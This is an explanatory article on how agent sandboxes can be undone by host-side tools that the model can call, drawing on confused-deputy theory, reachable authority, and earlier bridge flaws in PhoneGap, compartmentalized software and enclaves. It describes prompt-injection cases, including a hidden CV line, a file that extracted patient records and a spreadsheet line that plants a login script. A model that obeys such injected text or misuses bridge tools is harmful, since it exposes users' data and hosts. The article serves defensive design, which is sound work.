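# Sandboxes that hold while a function across the boundary is open to the AI model

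## How agents, sandboxes and tools fit together

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and gives it functions to use, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. The model picks the next step, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task ends. Agents often run code that nobody has reviewed, so developers often put that code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can read, change or contact. The host is the machine and process outside the sandbox, where the agent program usually runs.

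The host can be harmed even when a sandbox works as designed. Microsoft found such a case in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents, which mistakenly let the model call a function that copied files out of a cloud sandbox.

### One request, step by step

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather lookup as its example. A developer writes a function, `get_weather`, and wants the model to be able to call it. That makes the function a tool. The model also needs a tool schema, which is a description of the tool's name, purpose and arguments. Here there is one argument, `location`, a piece of text described as a city name or zip code. The request then runs as follows, in the sequence that Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out:

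1. The agent program sends the model the user's message, together with the schemas of all the tools on offer.
2. The model replies with a structured block containing the tool's name and its arguments, in this case `get_weather` and "New York".
3. The agent program reads the name and arguments out of the block and runs the matching function.
4. The program sends the model the conversation so far plus the function's output. The model either emits another call or finishes its answer.

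"The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes. It produces text and a program acts on that text, so a tool call can do only what the program's file permissions, network connection and stored passwords allow. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's own servers run the function, but the division of labour is the same. The model receives the function's schema and result but never its code, so two tools can look alike to the model even when one works inside a sealed container and the other writes to the developer's laptop.

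The schema often restricts little beyond an argument's type. `location`, for example, can be any text. If the argument were a file path, the same schema would accept every path on the disk. A developer can write a narrower schema, such as one that lists the permitted values, but a bare "string" is common. Values like these are model-controlled arguments, meaning that the model fills them in. Anyone who can steer the model can influence them.

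Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to external tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as the de facto standard for linking agents to business tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that developers expose their data and functions through MCP servers, and AI applications connect to those servers as clients. A client first requests a server's list of tools and later calls them by name. The July 2026 specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself. It requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement proper access controls, and it recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call. The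 author of each server has to write the validation and access controls, and the protocol still works without them.

### What a sandbox isolates

Sandboxes restrict access to files, other processes and the network. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run its shell commands in a sandbox, with the defaults described in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. By default, a sandboxed command can write only inside the project's working directory and can't reach an internet domain until the user approves it. But it can read the whole computer apart from certain denied directories. Unless the user blocks them too, the readable files include those where cloud credentials and SSH keys (used for logging in to other machines) are normally stored. The operating system enforces the limits on the command and every process it starts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has similar defaults on a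 user's own machine. It can write to the active workspace and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that an agent with open network access could send SSH keys out of the sandbox, and that one with unrestricted write access could tamper with system files to regain network access.

Four kinds of isolation are in common use:

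- An operating-system profile, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, confines a process that still runs on the host's own kernel, the core of the operating system.
- A container gives its processes their own file tree, process list and network stack, but also shares the host's kernel.
- A virtual machine runs a kernel of its own on virtualized hardware, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host.
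- A remote cloud session moves the work off the user's computer altogether, onto virtual machines in Anthropic's case and containers in OpenAI's.

A sandbox's protection depends on which parts of the agent run inside it, as well as on how strong it is. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, while the file-editing tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points in a session) run directly on the host. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine moves those parts inside too. Because a product can sandbox some tools and not others, the question of whether it is sandboxed has to be asked for each tool.

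### Why every useful sandbox has bridges

A sandbox with no openings would be very safe but of little use, because the project's files have to get in and the finished work has to get out. The openings are bridges, which are trusted functions or services that act on one side of an isolation boundary in response to requests from the other.

Some things have to cross the sandbox boundary, most obviously files. An operator can attach a project folder to the container, or functions on the host can copy single files in and out. Software packages also have to get in, because most code needs libraries that must be downloaded. Codex's cloud version installs them in a setup phase with network access, then starts the agent phase, which is offline by default. OpenAI removes any configured secrets between the two phases.

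An agent that opens pull requests needs to act with someone's GitHub account, but code running in the sandbox can read any key placed there. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend keeping the key outside. In Anthropic's version, a proxy, which is a relay program outside the sandbox, adds the key to each outgoing request. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* calls the same arrangement a credential broker. The agent never sees the key, but it can still make any request with it that the proxy will forward.

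Network access works in much the same way. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code have no direct route to the internet. They go through a local channel to a proxy server outside the sandbox, which checks the requested domain against a list of allowed domains. The isolation therefore depends on that check. The proxy relies on the hostname that the sandboxed program supplies and does not by default look inside encrypted traffic, so Anthropic cautions that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that are not on the list.

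These bridges all exist because they have some authority that the code inside the sandbox lacks, but they differ in what can trigger them. Codex's setup phase ends before the agent phase begins, so nothing the agent reads during its task can change what the setup phase did. A network proxy accepts requests from any code in the sandbox. Some bridges are tools, which the model calls directly with arguments it chooses.

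### A host tool offered to a sandboxed agent

TanStack AI, a library for building AI features into applications, includes this last kind as a standard feature. TanStack's *Tools* explains that "a host tool runs in your app, with your database and secrets." The developer defines a function and passes it to the library alongside the sandbox. The agent in the sandbox then calls it by name like any MCP tool. The call goes to the host, which runs the function and returns the result, so the function's code never enters the sandbox.

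This design is sensible because the database password stays on the host and the agent gets one narrow function instead of the whole database. To stop outsiders from calling the function, TanStack requires every call to include a random token that is unique to the run and held only by that run's agent.

The sample tool, `getTodos`, takes one argument, a user identifier that the model fills in, and returns that user's to-do items. The token shows only that the call came from this run's agent, and nothing else in the sample checks whether the run should have access to that user's list. Sample code leaves things out for brevity, and a developer could take the user's identity from the login session instead of from the model. TanStack calls a publicly reachable bridge safe because every call needs the token. That is true for outsiders who lack the token, unless they can steer the agent, which already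 has it and can make the calls for them.

Data also flows from the sandbox to the host. A TanStack host tool can open files in the sandbox, so text written by sandboxed code can become input to a program on the host.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can steer the agent through prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that gets the model to follow an outsider's instructions. Attackers sometimes type this text in directly, but with agents they more often put it in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate with no access to the system hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve it.

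David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix. Filtering for suspicious phrases has limited effect, since an attacker can always rephrase. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) also reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible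 stories.

Models have nevertheless become much harder to fool. The Decoder reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, which has since been followed by newer models. Attacks on it as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. These results suggest that any single attack is unlikely to succeed, but they are weaker as a guarantee. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent. Real attacks aren't random either, because attackers reuse what works and can leave it where thousands of agents will read it.

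Microsoft concludes that developers must treat any tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled input. The model may have taken a path or user identifier from the user's request, or it may have copied it from an untrusted web page, and the function receiving the value has no way to distinguish the two cases. According to David C, the possible damage is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its own authority. Checking arguments also helps when the model simply makes a mistake, because the check refuses a forbidden path regardless of why the model supplied it.

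### Three ways for isolation to fail

Sometimes the sandbox itself fails. Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let code inside a container escape. The fix is to patch the flaw or use stronger isolation. For stronger isolation, Anthropic suggests a virtual machine or gVisor, which intercepts a container's requests before they reach the host's kernel.

Sometimes the sandbox is sound but misconfigured. Anthropic lists several ways this can happen with Claude Code, all fixable with better settings. A user can give sandboxed commands access to the control socket of Docker, the program that manages containers, which in effect gives them control of the host. A user can also make too many folders writable, including folders with programs or startup files that will later run outside the sandbox. Or the sandbox may fail to start because a component is missing, in which case Claude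 Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it.

Sometimes a sandbox works and its settings are correct, but the model can still use a bridge to do what the sandbox forbids. Code in the sandbox cannot write to the host, but the model can call a function on the host that does, and choose where it writes.

The last two overlap somewhat. Docker's management service is itself a trusted program on the host that acts on requests, so opening its socket to a sandbox is both a bad setting and a bad bridge. In practice, the two can be distinguished by how the hole is repaired. If a tighter sandbox setting closes it, the configuration was at fault. The Semantic Kernel repair instead removed the file-copying function from the model's list of tools and restricted the paths the function would accept. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because the process that wrote the file ran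 outside it.

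## Why a callable bridge can undo isolation

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on guarding stored data against unauthorized use, defines a completely isolated system as one that separates its users into compartments with no possible flow of information or control between them. A sandbox with a callable bridge is not completely isolated, because a call is a flow of control. The host behind the bridge is closer to what the paper calls a protected subsystem, a group of procedures and data that outsiders can use only by calling designated procedures. Its safety depends on what those procedures will do for a caller.

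Two of the paper's design principles apply here. Least privilege means that each program and user should have only the privileges the job needs. Complete mediation means that the system should check every access to every object against the access rules. A copy tool that can write anywhere on the disk, when its job needs one folder, clearly breaks the first principle. Whether it breaks the second is less clear, because the operating system does check every write the tool makes, but against the agent program's permissions, which allow the write.

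### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a check of this kind that let the wrong person through. The story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept its FORTRAN compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone could run the compiler and could name a file to receive debugging output.
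2. The staff wanted statistics on how people used the language, so they had the compiler record them in a file in SYSX. To make this possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.
3. SYSX also held the company's billing file.
4. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system found that the compiler had the license and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

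Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse SYSX, because some people have legitimate access to that directory, and the name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare tried adding conditions to the operating system's rule for opening files, until the rule had fourteen "and"s and "or"s in it. It also added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using. That worked for the compiler, but other applications soon needed more than two.

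According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license, and "no way to keep them apart." The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its authors wrote it, but became wrong when someone else later granted the license. Agent tools can go wrong in the same way. A file-copying function that is safe while only the application's own code calls it becomes unsafe once someone offers it to a model, as happened in Semantic Kernel.

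Hardy's solution is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the debugging output. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not direct output there, and the compiler would not need to examine any names.

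### Reachable authority

The user at Tymshare had no permission to write to the billing file but overwrote it anyway. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) distinguishes permission, which covers what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, from authority, which also covers the effects it can cause through other programs. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission.

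Alan Karp gives another example in Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a mailing-list thread about these two words. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file behind a home page. The server shows the file's contents to every visitor, so secrets in it are exposed, though a list of permissions would suggest they are safe. Karp adds that your authority changes when the program you call changes its behaviour, even if your permissions stay the same. An update to an MCP server can therefore give an agent new powers without changing the agent's list of tools.

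For an agent, the quantity to work out is its reachable authority, meaning everything the model can bring about through its tools. Start with the effects that code in the sandbox can cause by itself and with the values the model can supply, which are any text it can compose or has read. Then:

1. For each tool, consider every argument the model could supply and the tool would accept, and add the effects of those calls.
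2. Add whatever the calls return to the values the model can supply.
3. If a call leaves behind something that another program will act on, add what that program does with it.
4. Repeat until nothing new turns up.

In symbols, if *C* is the set of effects of sandboxed code and *E(t, v)* is the set of effects of calling tool *t* with value *v*, including what other programs later do, then

Reach = *C* ∪ ⋃ *E(t, v)*, over every tool *t* and every value *v* the model can come to supply.

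Isolation protects a file from being changed only if no change to that file is in this set. The same goes for reading it.

The second step matters because, although the model can choose any argument, it can choose only values that it has or can work out. Miller and Shapiro point out that the only thing that stops a program from using a piece of data is not having it, and anyone who can work out your private key has it. A tool that sends arbitrary text can't leak a password the model has never seen, but it can once a second tool lets the model read the password file.

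The calculation gives an upper limit. Miller and Shapiro describe a "no" from such a limit as reliable and any other answer as a "maybe", because a program that could cause some harm may never do so. Knowing how some of the programs behave tightens the limit. With agents, it is sensible to assume nothing about what the model will choose but take full account of the checks in the tool's code. A reviewer can read and verify a ten-line function that refuses every path outside one folder, but can't do the same for a model's future choices.

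### Ten folders and one copy tool

Suppose a developer's laptop has ten folders. The developer's account can write to eight of them, and the other two belong to the administrator. The agent program runs on the laptop under the developer's account, but the agent's code runs in a sandbox that shares none of the ten folders. A made-up tool, `save_file`, runs on the laptop outside the sandbox and copies a finished file out of it.

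| Arrangement | Host folders the model can change |
| --- | --- |
| No copy tool | 0 |
| Copy tool, with the model choosing the destination path | 8 |
| Copy tool, with the destination fixed to a folder called `outbox` | 1 |
| The same, plus a nightly job that runs scripts from `outbox` under the developer's account | 8 |
| The same, with the nightly job running as administrator | 10 |

The sandbox is the same in all five rows. In the second row, the count depends only on what the developer's account can write to, so a stronger sandbox would not change it.

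Fixing the destination reduces the count to one, provided that the tool also rejects file names that lead out of the folder. Whether it stays at one depends on which programs read `outbox`. If the developer only opens the files in an image viewer, this adds little access unless the viewer has a flaw. A job that executes the files adds everything the job can do, which can be more than the agent program could do directly, as the last row shows. The eight in the second row also counts only direct writes, and it would rise to ten if an administrator's program ran files from any of those eight folders.

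Counting folders is a crude measure, because one folder of programs that start at login matters more than several folders of photographs, but it does show how much access a single free argument adds. Miller and Shapiro make the same comparison with two Unix commands. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. To open those files itself, the program needs the right to open any file the user might have named, so even its minimum authority covers the user's whole file system. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` produces the same copy, but the user's shell opens both files and passes them to the program already open, so the program needs access only to those two files.

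A tool with a free path argument works like `cp`, in that the model can choose where the data goes. To make it work like `cat`, which writes to an output chosen outside the command, a part of the agent program that the model doesn't control has to choose the destination. The model might still pick among a few labelled destinations, since the program won't send data anywhere if it doesn't recognize the label.

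### Why harmless tools can be dangerous together

A tool that only reads documents can't leak a secret by itself, and neither can one that only sends messages. An agent with both can read a confidential document, summarize it and send the summary to a stranger. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "permission laundering", where the agent passes the permission check on every tool but the overall effect is still unsafe.

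Two tools can also be linked through the state of the machine, even when no value passes from one call to the next. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of an agent that copies a sensitive file into a repository and later opens that repository to every user on the machine. Either step could be a reasonable part of a task. Siu and colleagues concede that their checks would miss the combination, because the checks test whether each action serves the user's goal and don't track how changes to the machine add up.

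Reviewing tools one at a time therefore isn't enough, and the number of combinations to review grows quickly. Twenty tools make 380 ordered pairs, not counting chains of three or more. Jiang and colleagues avoid listing combinations by attaching the restrictions to the data. Each value has a list of the places it may go, and a value made from several others may go only where all of them may. For example, if a confidential report may go only to the user's screen and an internal wiki, and a public template may go anywhere, a letter made from both may go only to the screen and the wiki.

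They implemented this as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, and they limit their claims to data movements the proxy can see. This limit matters for sandboxed agents because code in a sandbox can read, rewrite and merge files without making a tool call. A cautious version of the rule would have to treat everything that leaves the sandbox as if it contained everything that had entered it.

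### A formal definition of the confused deputy

Siu and colleagues also put Hardy's idea into exact terms. They describe permissions as a set *R* of pairs, where (*a*, *b*) in *R* means that *a* may access or influence *b*. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target and

(user, target) ∉ *R*, but (agent, target) ∈ *R*,

where the user has logged in and started the task. In their example an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee may not open the personnel database, but the agent may, and it runs the query.

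Their general test for a secure action has some difficulty with this example. The instruction must come from an authenticated source or serve the user's goal, and the salary request does both. The remaining check is whether the source of the data in a call is allowed to send it to the call's destination. If the system traces the query back to the employee, this check stops the call. If it records the agent as the source, because the agent composed the query, the call goes through. Hardy's operating system worked in the second way, checking the compiler's license and ignoring the user.

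The confused deputy definition fits less well when the weaker party is a piece of text. Suppose the developer with the ten folders asks for a chart, and a line hidden in the spreadsheet gets the model to save a program in a folder whose contents run at login. The developer is allowed to write to that folder, so (user, target) is in *R* and the definition doesn't apply. Siu and colleagues would class this as indirect prompt injection, which by their definition requires that the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and that the action doesn't serve the user's task. The second condition is there because agents often should follow outside text, such as a recipe's oven temperature. If the hidden line instead led a shared to-do application to fetch someone else's list, the confused deputy definition would apply because the logged-in user has no right to that list, regardless of who wrote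 the line.

Sandboxed code can print text that steers the model, which is the same case as the spreadsheet. It can also call some bridges itself, such as a network proxy, without a model choosing the call. The framework covers only actions that a model selects, so in this second case it applies only to the earlier decision to run the code.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, has a broader definition that handles this better. It needs a weaker party *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege, and it sets four conditions:

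- *U* lacks the privilege.
- *D* has it.
- *U* sends *D* a request.
- *D* exercises the privilege as a consequence.

*U* can be a human user, a service account or a running program, as long as it has an identity and a set of privileges. Sandboxed code qualifies, since a sandbox profile is in effect a list of privileges. A spreadsheet has no privileges and sends no requests, but its author can be *U*. The author has no rights on the developer's laptop, and the hidden line is the request. Counting the hidden line as a request stretches the term a little, but it describes what happened more accurately than a definition that covers only the developer.

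The effect of Gallo's proposed remedy depends on which party is the weaker one. Each step in a chain of programs may use only privileges that the original request carried, and a later step can drop privileges but never add them. This stops the salary query, because the employee's request never carried access to the database. In the spreadsheet case, it stops the write to the login folder only if the developer's request carried a narrow grant, such as permission to write to `outbox`. If the request carried all of the developer's rights, the rule allows the write because those rights include it.

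Other authors already apply the term "confused deputy" to agents misled by text. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses it for an agent that injected content manipulates into using its legitimate authority for an attacker: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) does the same and lists how agents differ from the operating-system case: the component making the decision is probabilistic and depends on its prompt; authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services; and the harmful request arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit call. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarize invoices, and a message in the inbox asks for a payment. The agent passes the job to a second agent without saying that the task was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential and cannot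 tell where the request came from.

### The dispute over the name

Security specialists mostly agree on the mechanism, but they disagree about whether to call it a confused deputy, excess permission or a flaw in language models. The name matters because each one suggests a different fix.

Quarkslab, a security company, argued in February 2026 that the confused deputy "isn't an AI issue; it's an authorization issue." It built a deliberately weak medical assistant with a tool that fetched a patient's history by patient number. Logged in as one patient, the testers asked for another patient's history and got it. They then added a standing instruction telling the model to serve only the logged-in patient. The same request now failed, but a file with hidden instructions got the records out again. When they changed the tool to compare the patient number with the login session, the tool blocked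 the request, even with the original weak instructions. A shorter version took the patient number from the session, so the model no longer supplied it.

The test used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024, and a current model might well have ignored the file. The repair would work with either model because the tool never relies on the model's judgement. The repair is a form of per-call authorization, in which software outside the model checks whether each call is allowed with its specific arguments.

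OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, describes the problem as excess. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that allows damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction." It gives three causes: tools that can do more than the task needs, permissions on other systems that are too broad, and important actions that nobody has to approve. One of its examples is a tool left over from development that the model can still call. This account has the advantage of covering mistakes the model makes on its own, when there is no attacker for a deputy to serve.

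OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in its 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The announcement of the list (OWASP, 2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who says expert judgement and the record of incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency. Prompt injection stayed first on expert judgement, although it would not have made the top ten by incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks become public. That may be true but would be difficult to check.

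In the *Permity* thread, Mark Miller, co-author of *Paradigm Regained*, calls the confused deputy "one of many forms of excess authority bug", in which someone ends up with more authority than intended. Cutting the deputy's permissions to the minimum doesn't always remove that excess authority. Suppose Tymshare had let its compiler write to the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX. The billing file would have been safe, but a user could still have ruined the statistics by naming that file as the place for debugging output. The compiler needed permission to write there, so its users would have had excess authority even though the compiler had no excess permission. Hardy warns about this case in a brief aside.

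The third view places the fault in the model. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) calls language-model agents "confused deputies by construction", because they act on instructions that may be hostile or ambiguous. David C argues that developers can repair a classical confused deputy but not a language model. David C and Quarkslab seem to contradict each other because they have different deputies in mind. Quarkslab's deputy is the tool, which a programmer can repair with a few lines of code, while David C's is the model, which nobody yet knows how to repair completely. They largely agree on what to build, since David C also recommends safeguards outside the model.

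They would disagree about an assistant that has to read a person's email and send replies. It has only the tools and permissions it needs, and its user may write to anyone, so a check on the user's rights approves every message. A hostile email could still get it to forward private correspondence. For such cases, David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The assistant would then lose the ability to send mail after reading a stranger's email, which is safe but makes it much less useful. OWASP instead suggests having the user review each draft and press "send". David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

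## What earlier software showed about bridges

Programmers built bridges across isolation boundaries long before agents existed, and researchers have counted the faults in several kinds of bridge. Three studies cover systems that contained no language model: mobile apps, programs split into compartments, and enclaves, which are regions of memory that the processor protects from the rest of the machine.

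### Web pages with access to the phone

An Android app can display web pages inside itself with WebView, an embedded browser. Scripts in those pages can't normally reach the phone's contacts, camera or files. A developer who wants a page to have such access can use a function called `addJavascriptInterface`, which works as follows:

1. The developer writes a Java class whose methods do the privileged work, and marks the methods that web pages may call.
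2. The app attaches an object of this class to the WebView under a name the developer chooses.
3. A script in the page finds an object with that name and calls its methods like any other JavaScript function.
4. The script waits while the app runs the Java method with the app's own permissions, then receives the result.

OWASP's *MASTG-DEMO-0097* shows a "contact support" page built this way. One of its three methods returns the user's name, email address and login token. The method is meant for the support form, but any script running in the page can call it.

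A page can also contain frames, which are separate pages shown inside it, and many advertisements arrive in them. Browsers keep frames apart with the same-origin policy, under which a script can't read content from another origin (a combination of protocol, domain and port). This separation doesn't cover the Java object. According to Android Developers' *WebView*, the object appears in every frame, and the app can't verify where the calling frame came from. In early Android versions, a script could also use the exposed object to reach Java methods that the developer hadn't meant to expose, and take over the app.

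In *Breaking and Fixing Origin-Based Access Control in Hybrid Web/Mobile Application Frameworks*, Georgiev, Jana and Shmatikov (2014) measured how many apps exposed phone resources to outside web content. They studied PhoneGap, then the most popular framework for writing mobile apps in web languages. PhoneGap's bridges, some of which used `addJavascriptInterface`, gave an app's pages access to 16 kinds of phone resource by default.

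Researchers collected 128,000 free apps from Google Play in early 2013 and found that 7,167 used PhoneGap. Their tool extracted the web pages from each of these, loaded them and recorded which domains supplied content. It found that 3,328 apps loaded outside content over an unencrypted connection, so anyone controlling the network could alter that content. Another 45 loaded outside content only over encrypted connections, and the remaining 3,794 loaded none. In 407 apps, at least 20 domains could get the phone's precise location.

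These figures measure exposure. Georgiev and colleagues didn't look for attackers who had used it, but they injected test scripts into a random sample of the exposed apps and confirmed that the scripts could reach the phone's resources. The tool probably missed some domains because it followed links only one step from the pages inside the app.

PhoneGap did have a defence, an allowlist of domains that each developer could fill in. It failed for several reasons:

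- On Android, the check that blocked unlisted pages did not run when a frame loaded, so an advertisement could come from any domain. Version 2.6 fixed this.
- The check compared only the beginning of a domain name, so a longer name that began with a permitted one also passed.
- PhoneGap had several bridge mechanisms, and a script could choose which to use. One unprotected mechanism was enough to defeat the checks on the others.

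The allowlist also controlled the wrong thing. Once PhoneGap fixed the frame problem, the allowlist blocked everything from unlisted domains, including harmless images and the ads that funded free apps. Advertising auctions often pick the advertiser while the app is running, so a developer can't list the domains in advance. In the sample, 2,124 apps permitted every domain, which would have left them exposed even if the check had worked.

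Georgiev and colleagues repaired this with NoFrak, a modified PhoneGap that lets any content load but restricts which origins can use the bridges. It creates a random token for each permitted origin and puts it in browser storage that only that origin can read. Every bridge call must include a valid token. The change took 393 new lines of Java and six altered lines of JavaScript, and it slowed bridge calls by less than 6 percent. Existing apps needed no changes to their own code, though developers had to rebuild them.

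Android Developers' *Access native APIs with JavaScript bridge* now labels `addJavascriptInterface` a legacy method. It recommends a replacement that requires a list of allowed origins and tells the app the origin of each message.

### Programs split into compartments

A developer can limit the damage from a flaw by splitting a program into compartments, each with its own private memory. An image converter, for example, might keep the library that reads a risky file format in its own compartment. Function calls between formerly trusted parts of the program then become bridges, although nobody wrote those functions to handle a hostile caller.

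*Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in ImageMagick, an image converter that uses the Ghostscript library. An existing tool can move Ghostscript into a separate process, but Ghostscript still passes messages back by calling a function in ImageMagick. It supplies the message, its length and the place in memory to copy it to. ImageMagick makes the copy without checking any of these, so a compromised Ghostscript can write anywhere in ImageMagick's memory. In a safer design, ImageMagick sets aside the memory itself, so it knows the location and size.

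ConfFuzz looks for such faults systematically. It is a fuzzer, a program that feeds altered data to software to make it fail. ConfFuzz runs an ordinary, unsplit program and intercepts calls at a place where a developer might divide the program. It changes the arguments, return values and shared data passing through, while a separate detector checks for memory errors. It then discards duplicate crashes and any crash in the part acting as the attacker. In some tests, a hostile library attacked the program using it, and in others, a hostile program attacked a library that guards secrets.

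ConfFuzz tested 39 scenarios drawn from 25 applications and found 629 distinct faults from 15,371 crashes. Only three scenarios had no faults, and more than three quarters had at least one that let the attacker cause an improper write to memory.

The total doesn't estimate how many faults a finished product would have, because the programs had not been split, and a team splitting them carefully might add checks that were missing when ConfFuzz tested them. Some crashes would also be of little use to an attacker. But fuzzing misses faults too, and in one scenario the test reached only 4 percent of the functions at the boundary. At least one fault was already serious without any splitting. It was a decade-old error in how `sudo`, a program for running commands with another user's rights, handled short passwords.

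Lefeuvre and colleagues found essentially no correlation between the number of functions at a boundary and the number of faults. In their test, the interface between the Apache web server and its add-on modules had a single function but produced 71 faults. That function passes the module a record with more than 75 fields, many of which point to the server's internal data. When they moved the boundary to the library that the module used, the interface had more functions, but the number of faults fell by a factor of 5.5 because the library had no access to that data.

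The fault-free scenarios had one-way interfaces. In one, a program sends statistics to a library, which writes them to a file and returns nothing. Testing found no such faults in any of that interface's 47 functions, and a manual review confirmed that none were possible.

In a third of the scenarios with a hostile library, the library could also crash more than one other component, usually because a trusted component had passed on the bad values it received. The web client `curl`, for instance, forwarded altered data from an isolated library to its encryption library, although the two libraries never communicate directly. The check is hard to place correctly in such cases, since the component that receives the data first may not have the information needed to validate it.

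Several research projects had tried to isolate OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to protect its keys. At one of the proposed boundaries, an encryption function lets the caller choose the memory locations of both the data and the key. A caller can give the location of a protected key as the data to encrypt, then recover that key from the output. The library reads the protected memory for the caller, who never touches it, much as Hardy's compiler wrote to the billing file for its user. The library can prevent this by keeping its own record of valid keys and refusing any data location that overlaps one.

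### Enclaves and their checks

An enclave protects a small piece of trusted code from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. Outside code can't read the enclave's memory, but it can send requests. A library called a shielding runtime checks the incoming values and copies data in and out of the enclave.

In *A Tale of Two Worlds* (2019), Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues manually reviewed the source code of eight such runtimes, including Intel's, Microsoft's and Google's. They found 35 missing or incorrect checks, with new flaws in every runtime, and used some of them to extract complete encryption keys. The developers acknowledged the flaws. A later talk by Van Bulck and Alder, *Ramming Enclave Gates*, raised the count to more than 40.

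The reviewers chose the eight runtimes for their popularity, not at random, and left out one other, OP-TEE, because its checks had already been examined thoroughly. The result is therefore good evidence that capable teams often get this code wrong, but it doesn't show that every bridge is faulty.

Many requests include a memory address where the enclave should read its input or write its answer. The enclave can access its own secrets, so the runtime has to refuse any address that points inside. Some runtimes lacked this check. Others had one that didn't work:

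- Microsoft's runtime rejected a forbidden address but then wrote an error code to that same address. An attacker could exploit this only through an old entry point that Microsoft had left in the code and later removed.
- Google's runtime refused data that lay entirely inside the enclave, when it should have accepted only data entirely outside. Data that straddled the edge passed the check.
- Graphene-SGX, which runs ordinary Linux programs in enclaves, checked an address held in shared memory and then read it again before use. Outside code could change it in between. The runtime should have copied the address into the enclave first and checked the copy.
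- Fortanix wrote its runtime in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. Even so, adding a very large length to an address could produce a number too big to store, which wrapped around to a small one and passed the check.

A repair can also go wrong when another team adopts it. Intel's runtime rejected text at forbidden addresses only after measuring its length, so an attacker who controlled the operating system could watch the measurement and learn where the zero bytes in the enclave's memory were. Van Bulck and colleagues recovered a complete key this way after 881 encryptions on average. Intel changed the runtime to take the length from the caller, copy the text into the enclave and add an end marker. Microsoft appears to have adopted the same approach but left out the end marker, so code in the enclave could read or write past the end of the text, which was more dangerous than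 the leak the change was meant to prevent.

### What changes when the caller is a language model

In the ImageMagick and enclave cases, the attacker didn't have to break the isolation, because trusted code on the other side did the forbidden read or write for them. The same applies to agents. As their sandboxes get harder to escape, more of the remaining risk is in the functions that cross the boundary.

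In the older systems, though, callers that weren't malicious had fixed behaviour. A PhoneGap app requested the user's location only where its developer had written the call, and a developer could find those places by reading the code. A model chooses its calls during the task, so a tool added for one purpose is available for every other task the agent performs, even when nobody is attacking it.

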